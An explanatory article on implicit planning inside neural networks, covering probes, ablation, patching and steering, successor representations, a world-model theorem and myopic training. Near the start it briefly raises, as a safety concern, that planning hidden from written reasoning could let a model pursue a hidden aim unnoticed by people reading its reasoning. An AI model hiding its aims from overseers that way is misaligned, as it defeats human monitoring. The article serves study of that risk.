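# Implicit planning without chain of thought: how a model's internal representation can carry future consequences into an immediate decision

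## Choosing well without writing out the steps

Implicit planning is planning that a neural network does in its internal activations, without outputting any of the steps. Machine learning researchers study it because networks often choose a word or a move immediately, yet the choice makes sense only in light of what comes later. Psychologists encountered a similar puzzle much earlier, when rats took a sensible route through a maze that they had never practised.

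Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model can continue well with "an accountant". It has to write "an" first, but "an" is right only because the noun after it begins with a vowel. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced this choice inside an open model, Qwen-3 14B. They found that the model represents "accountant" before it writes the article, and that this representation makes "an" more likely.

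People often supervise AI systems by reading the reasoning that the systems write out. Hanna and Ameisen point out that unwritten planning could let a model pursue a hidden aim without alerting those readers.

### What happens between one word and the next

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers that each revise them. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, which produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

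Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describe a step that, leaving out some rescaling, comes to this:

h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

Here h stands for the hidden states at all positions. Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. At each position, it gives every earlier position a weight and adds in a weighted mix of information from their hidden states. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

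Attention lets a model form a plan before it makes a choice. The model can compute something at the end of a question, store it in the hidden state there, and use it ten words later. However, it cannot keep computing for as long as a problem needs. Layer 20 at one position can read what layer 19 produced at earlier positions, but not what layer 40 produced, so a chain of dependent steps has to fit within the number of layers.

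Chain of thought loosens that limit. The model writes intermediate reasoning as text, and each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next forward pass can build on the result of the last. A reflexive decision is an answer or action that the model produces without first writing out reasoning or running an external search.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot reason in any principled way. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this argument applies to planning in hidden states. They reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains possible, and that people, whose general planning is also limited, still plan ahead when they speak. The fixed number of layers rules out planning of unlimited depth, but not looking two or three steps ahead.

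### Two kinds of future

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the action a motor command. A world model predicts the situation that will follow an action. Some systems keep a separate world model and search through it before each move. Others have only a policy, so any predictions they make about consequences have to be in the policy's hidden states.

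Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy towards actions that earn reward, while imitation learning trains it to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Ordinary language model training closely resembles imitation learning, because the model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Imitation makes evidence of planning harder to interpret, since a model can reproduce the results of an expert's planning without planning itself.

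Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the model outputs the representations used for planning, and implicit when those representations are part of its hidden states. Explicit planning includes written reasoning, a search program's list of possible moves, and a generated video of what a robot is about to do.

A hidden state may carry information about the model's own later output, as with "accountant", or about the environment's response to an action. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. For every square on the board, they tested whether the hidden states reveal from which side the player will next step onto it, which is the network's own action, and in which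 direction the next box to leave it will go, which is the environment's response.

A model can make a prediction about its own output come true by acting on it, but its prediction that a box will move is wrong if a wall is in the way. In Sokoban, the player's moves completely determine where the boxes go, so future actions and their effects are closely linked. With an opponent, a customer or a slippery floor, the same action can lead to different results. Evidence that a model prepares for its own next noun is therefore only weak evidence that it anticipates what other people or objects will do.

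### Decodable, used, compared

"The network plans" can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own test. The weakest is that someone with access to the hidden state can decode from it what will come later. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that its present choice would be different without it. The strongest is that the network compares alternative actions by their consequences.

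For decodability the standard test is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from hidden states. In its simplest form it computes

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a class. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible enough probe may work the answer out for itself. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019: train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. Bush and colleagues used another control and gave a second set of probes nothing but the raw Sokoban board. The probes that read hidden states did far better, so the network had done some of the work of prediction itself.

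Even an excellent probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and a toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it. The network takes three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit can recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but setting that unit to zero would leave the output at 9.

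A probe can also decode facts about a model's future output simply because that output follows a regular pattern. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its coming tokens, but the task requires no planning.

### Changing the hidden state

To show that a model uses information in its hidden state, a researcher has to change that state, let the rest of the forward pass run, and see whether the output changes. One way to do this is ablation, which removes a piece of information, for instance by setting the numbers that carry it to zero or to their average. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the representation of "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an".

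Activation patching replaces part of the internal state with what the same part contained during a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues measure its effect as

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "an" over "a". One might run the model on a sentence that calls for "a biologist" and copy a piece of that run into the accountant sentence. If "an" gives way to "a", the copied piece matters. The choice of piece is delicate, however. Copy the whole hidden state from a late layer and the finished decision to write "a" comes along with it, so the result would say nothing about the noun.

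Steering adds a direction to the hidden state:

h_steered = h + α·v

Here v is usually the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of inputs, and α sets the strength. Maar and colleagues computed this difference for questions with two different nouns as answers, such as "eye" and "heart", at a single position near the end of the question. Adding it only at that position changed both the answer and the words leading up to it. This is good evidence that the model uses the information represented there, because the change at one early position affected the choice of a later word through the model's own computation.

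Interventions can miss a real effect or produce a spurious one. Ablation may leave behaviour unchanged because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, so a null result does not prove that the information is unused. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier studies found that an intervention can leave traces of the property it was supposed to remove, or mostly damage other properties correlated with it. The effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and architecture, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that worked well on a model called BAGEL, but no intervention on what the probe found had a selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled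 with the model's general abilities.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would stay the same if a component feeding into it changed. For example, a patch that shifts the output score by 0.5 might shift it by a different amount after such a change. When they tested this on a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The usual assumption that the effect stays the same therefore held up in that case, though it had to be tested.

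A network compares two options if the weight it gives one depends on the other. Suppose it must choose between two routes. To show that it compares them, a researcher would want to find both routes in the hidden states, each with a predicted outcome, and then check that worsening one route's predicted outcome shifts the choice to the other. The effect should also depend on how good the other route looks, and testing that requires changing both predicted outcomes at once.

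No experiment described so far does all of this, though Bush and colleagues come closest. They require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Their steering experiments support the last requirement well, because altering what the network encoded about particular squares made it take a longer route than it otherwise would have. For evaluation, they offer examples in which the probes first show a route that looks good but cannot work and then, after more computation, a longer one that can. The network could be weighing the routes against each other in these examples, but a network could also repair a bad route by a learned rule, without ever representing two routes at once.

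### Where a good reflex comes from

When a policy immediately makes a farsighted choice, it may be following a habit learned in training because the action led to good results. Or it may be using a stored prediction of which situations tend to follow the current one (the successor representation is the standard mathematical version). A third possibility is that the network computes possible futures afresh during the forward pass.

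Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated learners of these kinds in small mazes. The simplest stores a value V for each place s, its estimate of the reward still to come, and after a step from s to a neighbouring place s′ it updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where R is the reward just received, α the learning rate and γ a discount on later rewards. Only the place it has just left gets a new value. News about a distant part of the maze reaches the start slowly, through repeated walks.

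Two changes to the maze separate the learners. In the first, the agent explores without reward, and the experimenter then places it directly at a spot that now has one. A learner with habits chooses no better at the start of the maze, because it has never walked from there to the reward. A learner with stored predictions already has an estimate of how often it will reach that spot from the start, so it combines this estimate with the new reward and heads the right way on the first try. In the second, a barrier closes the usual path, and the agent discovers it only from the adjacent square. The stored predictions are then out of date everywhere else, so this learner walks towards the barrier. A learner that stores where each single step leads, and works out the route from these steps when it has to choose, takes the detour.

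| Origin of the choice | What training stores | Reward moves | Path closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The long-run value of each place | Fails | Fails |
| Stored prediction | The places likely to follow each place | Adapts | Fails |
| Fresh computation | The result of each single step | Adapts | Adapts |

These are differences in kind, since Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let a failing learner pass. But the test must come before any further practice, including practice on remembered or simulated experience, because with enough practice even a learner with stored values passes.

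*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. Later they see only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and then choose between the two starting points. Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the transitions change. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* links this result to stored predictions. Behaviour that looks like planning may rely heavily on such predictions.

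A model can also combine a learned habit with a comparison of alternatives. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses training to turn a slow planner into a fast "habitual" policy that runs without planning. The policy still samples a few candidate actions (five are enough) and takes the one that a learned critic scores highest. The critic's scores rely on what it learned in training, so the policy can compare actions without working out what each would lead to.

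Applying the maze tests to a large trained network takes care because its weights usually no longer change, so it can only learn that a path is closed from its input, such as a wall on the board or a sentence in the prompt. If the network met thousands of walls in training, it may have learned a general habit of going round them. That explanation becomes less likely the less a position resembles anything in training. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban network on levels with extra boxes and targets, and on levels where walls appeared and disappeared during play, and their probes still detected plans forming. But networks can also apply habits to new positions, and nobody can say exactly how far those habits generalise. A correct move in an unfamiliar position is therefore better evidence of planning when probes and interventions also show what the network computed to choose it.

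## Theory of representations that hold expected futures

The successor representation formalizes the idea of stored predictions and shows how much an agent can know about the future without simulating it when choosing. A theorem from 2025 establishes that if an agent handles many goals well, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment behaves.

### Counting future visits

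Written out in full, the value of a place s is

V(s) = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the places the agent reaches on its next steps, R is the reward at each, γ is the discount, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows its policy.

One can add up the same sum place by place instead of step by step. If the agent passes through a place x on its first and third steps, x contributes R(x) + γ²R(x), or (1 + γ²)R(x). The factor (1 + γ²) depends on when the agent visits x and not on the reward there, so the agent can learn it separately from the rewards. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) showed how to do so, starting from the idea that two places should have similar representations if similar places follow them. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall are close together on a map, but they may lead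 to different parts of the maze.

The successor representation is a table with an entry for every pair of places:

M(s, x) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = x)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The term 1(sₜ₊₁ = x) equals 1 when the agent is at x on that step and 0 otherwise, so M(s, x) is the expected number of future visits to x, with later visits counting for less. Value is then the table times the rewards:

V(s) = Σₓ M(s, x) R(x)

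*Reward Bases* gets there by rebracketing. With T for the matrix of single-step probabilities under the agent's policy, and r for the list of rewards, the value of every place at once is

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r

and the bracket is the successor matrix. This version counts the agent's present place as a visit. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a long review of the subject, start counting at the next place, as the definition above does.

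An agent doesn't need to know T to learn M. The visits that follow s are the visit on the next step plus the discounted visits that follow from there:

M(s, x) = E[1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x)]

After each step from s to s′, the agent therefore nudges its estimate for every x:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

This is the update for habits, with a visit in place of the reward. Because the update doesn't use rewards, an agent can learn the whole table by wandering around an empty maze.

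Carvalho and colleagues point out that such a table is fast to use because it stores its answers in advance, but that it may return a wrong answer or none for a question nobody prepared for.

### A fork in the maze

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to L1 and then L2, and going right takes it to R1 and then R2. The discount is 0.9, L2 holds a reward of 10, R2 holds 6, and the other places hold nothing. To compare the two directions the agent needs a separate row for each, and Carvalho and colleagues give a version of the table that depends on the first action as well as the place. After enough practice it looks like this:

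| Starting point | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, going left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork, going right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| L1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent goes left.

The agent learns the 0.9 in the top row gradually. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, the first trip down the left side raises the entry from L1 to L2 to 0.5. The entry from the fork to L2 stays at 0, because the agent updated that entry before learning anything about L1. The fork entry rises to 0.225 on the second trip and 0.45 on the third. Information about distant places spreads backwards gradually, just as information about rewards does for a learner with habits.

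If the reward at L2 drops from 10 to 2 and the agent learns this, for instance by being placed directly at L2, the table does not change. Left is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and right is still worth 5.4, so the agent turns right on its next visit to the fork, without having simulated a route or taken a practice walk. Someone watching only its behaviour could easily conclude that it had deliberated. A learner with stored values would still have 9 for left and 5.4 for right, so it would go left.

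Next, the rewards stay at 2 and 6 but the exits are swapped, so that L1 leads to R2 and R1 leads to L2. Left is now the better direction, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, against 1.8 for right. The stored rows for the fork still describe the old maze, so they give 1.8 for left and 5.4 for right. The agent therefore goes right and collects the smaller reward.

Practice may not fix this quickly. As the agent keeps turning right, it learns that right ends at L2, and its estimate for right falls from 5.4 towards 1.8. But its row for left also still ends at L2, so left looks worth 1.8 too. With a learning rate below 1, the estimate for right approaches 1.8 but stays above it, so the agent will keep turning right forever unless it sometimes tries the direction that looks worse.

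### Whose future the table holds

M also depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. Carvalho and colleagues give an example in which two policies are compared in a small grid with the same walls and rewards. The entry in M from the agent's square to another square on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path.

Suppose that L1 in the fork also has a side door to an empty room, L3. The agent learns never to use it, so the entry for L3 in its row for going left is 0. If someone then puts a reward of 20 in L3, the true value of going left rises to 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the agent multiplies 20 by 0 and turns right. Placed at L1, it might well take the side door, since L3 is only one step away, but at the fork it doesn't know that it would.

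Unlike in the first version of the example, then, if a new reward would change the agent's choices further along the route, the stored visits are out of date even though no wall or door has moved. Carvalho and colleagues note that the estimates after a reward change are usually an improvement and a good first guess, but are not exactly right until the table reflects the new policy.

### From places to features

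A table of places becomes unmanageable when the "place" is a camera image or a page of text. Successor features replace visits with descriptions. Each situation s gets a list of numbers φ(s), such as whether milk or a knife is in view, and the rewards of a task are a weighted sum of those numbers:

R(s) = φ(s) · w

The list w says how much each feature matters for the present task. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect after taking action a:

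ψ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁)]

and the value of the action is ψ(s, a) · w. If φ just marks which place the agent is in, this reduces to the successor representation.

Carvalho and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows how to open a fridge and how to open a drawer. Its successor features predict an apple and milk for the fridge, and a fork and a knife for the drawer. Given the new task of getting milk, the agent puts all the weight on milk, scores both behaviours and opens the fridge. Under the general rule, called generalized policy improvement, the agent takes the action with the highest score under any of the behaviours it has learned. If the new w is a weighted sum of the old ones and the predictions are accurate, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best old one, though it may fall well short of the best possible.

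This kind of agent compares alternatives by predicting what each will lead to and weighing the predictions by its present goal. The comparison takes a few multiplications, which a network could plausibly fit into one forward pass. So comparing consequences doesn't require rollouts, and finding such a comparison inside a network would not show that the network had worked out the consequences step by step.

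What a state needs to contain depends on what it is trained to predict. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish states that can predict the total reward under one policy from states that can predict the reward after any sequence of actions. The second kind must hold information about the effects of actions the policy would never take. Their simplest example is a three-by-three grid in which only the right-hand column gives a reward. An agent can predict every reward from its column alone, so it needs only three states. Lehnert and Littman argue that earlier successor features learn the first kind of state and assume fixed transitions. Their proposed model learns the second kind, which remains useful in some tasks with different transitions, as long as the same situations still count as equivalent.

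Stored predictions can also replace part of explicit planning. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, group the places in a maze by their rows in the successor matrix. In a grid of 81 squares, the groups are its five rooms. Their agent plans from room to room and uses the matrix directly for moves within a room, which considerably reduces the computation needed for planning.

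### What people do when the maze changes

The finding that people struggle when connections change comes from two experiments that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017.

The first used the two sequences of three pictures described earlier. The 58 participants in the analysis each played 20 games. The final rewards swapped in eight games, the connections between the second and third pictures swapped in another eight, and nothing changed in the other four. Both kinds of swap changed the value of the starting pictures by the same amount, so a learner that recalculates everything from scratch should adjust equally to both.

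People adjusted more when the rewards swapped than when the connections did (p < 0.01), but they still adjusted far more to swapped connections than they did in games without a change (p < 0.001). They also took longer to answer after the connections swapped, as one would expect if they sometimes worked out the answer from single steps.

A simpler explanation is that people learn about connections more slowly than about rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding a condition much like the side door at L1. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, making choices until they reached a reward. In the added condition, a large new reward changed the best choice in a middle room, and therefore the best first choice, but left every connection the same. Someone who only learns connections slowly should handle this as well as any other change of reward, but a successor table should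 fail because it still contains the old choice in the middle room.

Momennejad and colleagues recruited 115 people online and excluded those who had not learned the original task, which left 88. The results matched the stored-prediction account. The odds that a participant switched to the newly better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a plain change of reward as after a change of connections, and 1.9 times as high as in the extra condition. The two harder conditions didn't differ detectably (p = 0.58), but in both, people switched much more often than when nothing had changed.

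Of the models that Momennejad and colleagues fitted, only a mixture of stored predictions and fresh computation reproduced this pattern. The mixture takes a weighted average of the values from each, and they treat it as a rough stand-in for whatever the brain does. People might, for example, update their stored predictions by replaying memories between trials.

Some details remain unresolved. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reuses the castle task with 130 low-risk drinkers. Its simulations include an alternative explanation, in which a learner plans from single steps but learns about rewards three times as fast as it learns about connections. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* says that much evidence suggests people use a successor representation, but nobody knows how they acquire it. Researchers have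 often assumed the update rule given above.

### A model hidden in the choices

The successor representation is a proposal about what an agent might store. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must have learned, given only that it performs well. They were responding in part to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an agent does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

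The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the current state completely and always has at least two actions. The agent is a policy that takes in the history so far and a goal, and returns one definite action. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

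A goal is a series of sub-goals to meet in order, or a choice between several such series. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The number of sub-goals in the longest series is the goal's depth, n. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth,

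P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and with δ = 0.5 it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal one.

The agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. For example, a door might open on 70% of pushes, and an investigator who doesn't know this figure might give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. After pressing a button, the agent can't improve its odds, because the goal prescribes every push. The first press therefore shows which outcome the agent's policy favours.

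The investigator repeats the question with larger and larger k. At k = 6 the red option wins with probability 0.35 and the blue one with 0.65, so an optimal agent presses blue. At k = 7 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it presses red. The agent switches at the median number of openings, which here is 7 out of 10, so the investigator can estimate the probability of an opening as 0.7 without the agent ever stating one. The investigator recovers the entire transition model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

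An agent with δ above 0 may switch somewhat early or late, since it can afford the worse option when the two are close. More pushes make up for this. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push needs one sub-goal for the push and another for its result, and the button adds one more. For the door, an optimal agent at that depth guarantees an error of at most 0.145. At depth 201, or a hundred pushes, the bound falls to 0.046. If the agent is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the bound at depth 201 is 0.145, the same as for an optimal agent at depth 21. So even poor performance on very long goals requires a lot of information about the environment. Rare transitions are a partial exception, because the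 error can be large relative to a small P, so the agent may know little about them.

The proof assumes competence at only a limited set of these either-or goals, not at every goal up to depth n, but this is still a demanding assumption. Choosing well between such goals is close to estimating the probability directly, and an agent could be excellent at cooking or booking flights without being able to choose sensibly between "at most 70" and "more than 70" openings in a hundred. Richens and colleagues expect that other, perhaps more natural, sets of tasks would also suffice, but the proof doesn't identify them.

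### Why short-sighted agents escape

The guarantee does not hold for a myopic agent, one whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices cannot be used to bound any single transition probability.

This is because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach a given set of states, not how likely that action is to succeed. If it knows that pushing a door works better than knocking, it will choose correctly whether pushing succeeds nine times in ten or once in a hundred. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's choices. With longer goals, the agent has to weigh one series of chances against another, so the sizes of the probabilities begin to affect its decision.

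"Myopic" here describes the agent's goals, not how fast it decides. The main theorem applies to an agent that answers in a single forward pass if its answers serve long goals well. The theorem does not cover whether a network of a given size can compute such answers in one pass.

Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simpler version of the either-or questions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For questions with a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But all of these agents were built to learn an explicit model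 of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract such a model, but it doesn't test whether a network without this component would develop one.

### Having a model and using it

Some papers interpret the theorem strongly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that agents work in, cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Both statements are compatible with the proof, as long as "containing" means only that the information can be recovered. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

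Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every goal and history that an agent will meet, and stores the answers in a table. The table passes the competence test, and an investigator could recover every transition probability from the actions it lists for different goals. Yet the engineer did all the planning in advance, and the agent only looks up an entry, without predicting or comparing outcomes. Real networks are far too small to store such a table, which is a good reason to expect them to compute something more compact, but the theorem doesn't establish what they compute.

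The successor representation offers a less artificial case. Lehnert and Littman show that one can invert the matrix to get the single-step probabilities back exactly:

T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

Here M is the version that counts the present place. An agent that only multiplies M by the rewards never performs this inversion. It stores a complete model of the maze under its policy, but in a form its decisions don't use.

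In the fork with swapped exits, this makes the agent miss the reward. Suppose that after the swap someone places the agent several times at L1 and R1, but never at the fork, so that it learns where L1 and R1 now lead. Its row for L1 now correctly points to R2, and its row for going left at the fork still correctly shows L1 as the next place. Together, the two rows show that left leads to the reward of 6. But the agent's rule uses only the row for the fork, which still has the old 0.9 for L2, so the agent turns right. A probe would find the correct connection from L1 to R2 in the agent's memory, but deleting that connection would not change its choice at the fork.

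Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from 1970, shows only that a good controller of a system acts deterministically, which is also true of a device that always does the same thing. The theorem has a reputation for proving that such a controller must be a model of the system. They object similarly to theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's behaviour, because this can be done even for an agent that acts at random. Their own procedure recovers the true probabilities of the environment, which it could not get from a random agent.

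The theorem also covers only new goals in an unchanging environment, so an agent could meet all its conditions and still fail when the exits swap. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) addresses changing environments. It shows that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which captures which variables influence which. Adapting to new environments provably takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The theorem about new goals also requires the agent to see everything relevant, which hardly any robot or language agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of what is relevant.

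## Whether next-token training prepares for later tokens

The theorem shows what a capable agent's choices must reveal, but not how training would put information about the future into a network. Ordinary language model training rewards preparation for later tokens, even though it scores each prediction only on the next token, because later predictions depend on earlier hidden states.

### How a later error changes an earlier computation

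During training, a model processes a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at position j is

ℓⱼ = −log p(the token that actually comes next)

and training lowers the average over all positions. It does so by computing a gradient, which gives, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

Suppose a passage mentions Oslo, and the word "Norwegian" appears a sentence later. The word right after "Oslo" might be "was" or "in", and knowing the country hardly helps to predict it. But attention lets the later position read the hidden state at "Oslo". If that state encoded the country, the model could give "Norwegian" a higher probability. During training, the gradient of the loss at "Norwegian" flows back through attention to the computation at "Oslo" and makes that computation more likely to encode the country.

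Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the gradient as a sum over positions that, leaving out a constant factor, comes to

∇L = Σᵢ (∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₂ + …)

where ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the part of the gradient of the loss at position j that passes through the computation at position i. The first term rewards position i for predicting its own next token, and all the others reward it for helping later positions. The model still cannot see the later words when it reads "Oslo". It learns from many passages what kind of information tends to become useful.

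### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training can reward preparation without producing much of it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a hidden state might contain information that later positions use. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that only later tokens need, like the country at "Oslo". In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the present prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too. In an article about chess, for example, the topic helps predict the next word and most of the words after it. A probe could then predict "queen" several tokens ahead better than chance, even though the model had prepared nothing for that word.

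To separate the two, Wu and colleagues train models myopically. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but training keeps only the ∇ᵢℓᵢ terms of the gradient, so an error at "Norwegian" no longer changes the computation at "Oslo".

Since a transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, it takes some care to say what a perfectly myopic model would be. Wu and colleagues define it as one whose weights θ̃ satisfy

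θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ

Here the weights that process the earlier positions stay fixed at θ̃, and only the weights for the present position vary. Given what the model computed at the earlier positions, no other weights would predict the present token better than θ̃. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a solution, but their proof relies on assumptions, such as a convex loss, that real transformers don't meet.

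The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for a model to predict almost as well as the best ordinary one.

However, the gap could be small even with a lot of pre-caching, if pre-caching worsened predictions of present tokens by nearly as much as it improved predictions of later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second measure. They train another network to predict the next token while it reads earlier hidden states from an ordinary, already trained model. This network never has to prepare for later tokens, so it should clearly beat the ordinary model if preparation makes that model much less accurate on present tokens.

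### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should pay. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the switch is 0, the correct output is just xₙ. If it is 1, the output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer, even though the value is useless for the present output. When the switch comes on, the second layer adds up the ten stored values. Without stored values, the model would have to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

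Ordinary training found the first solution. Linear probes recovered sin(10xₙ) from the hidden state after the first layer. They could not have computed it from xₙ alone, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. With p = 0.3, the loss divided by p was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

The ordinary model prepared for later positions even when they usually didn't use the preparation. At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model reached 0.096 in this setting, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

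Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros contain no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved and got 99% of the hardest problems right, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5% on the same problems. The myopic model's training did not reward useful computation at a padding zero, since the next token there is easy to predict without it.

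### Ordinary text

On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter architecture of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Reads the ordinary model's past, predicts only the present | 3.26 |
| Cannot read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on geometric average. Reading the past lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs provide about 94% of the benefit. The network that never had to prepare for later tokens gained only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on its immediate predictions.

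On a longer text, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one near the beginning, where there were few earlier tokens to use, and then fell behind. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary model does some pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest of these models.

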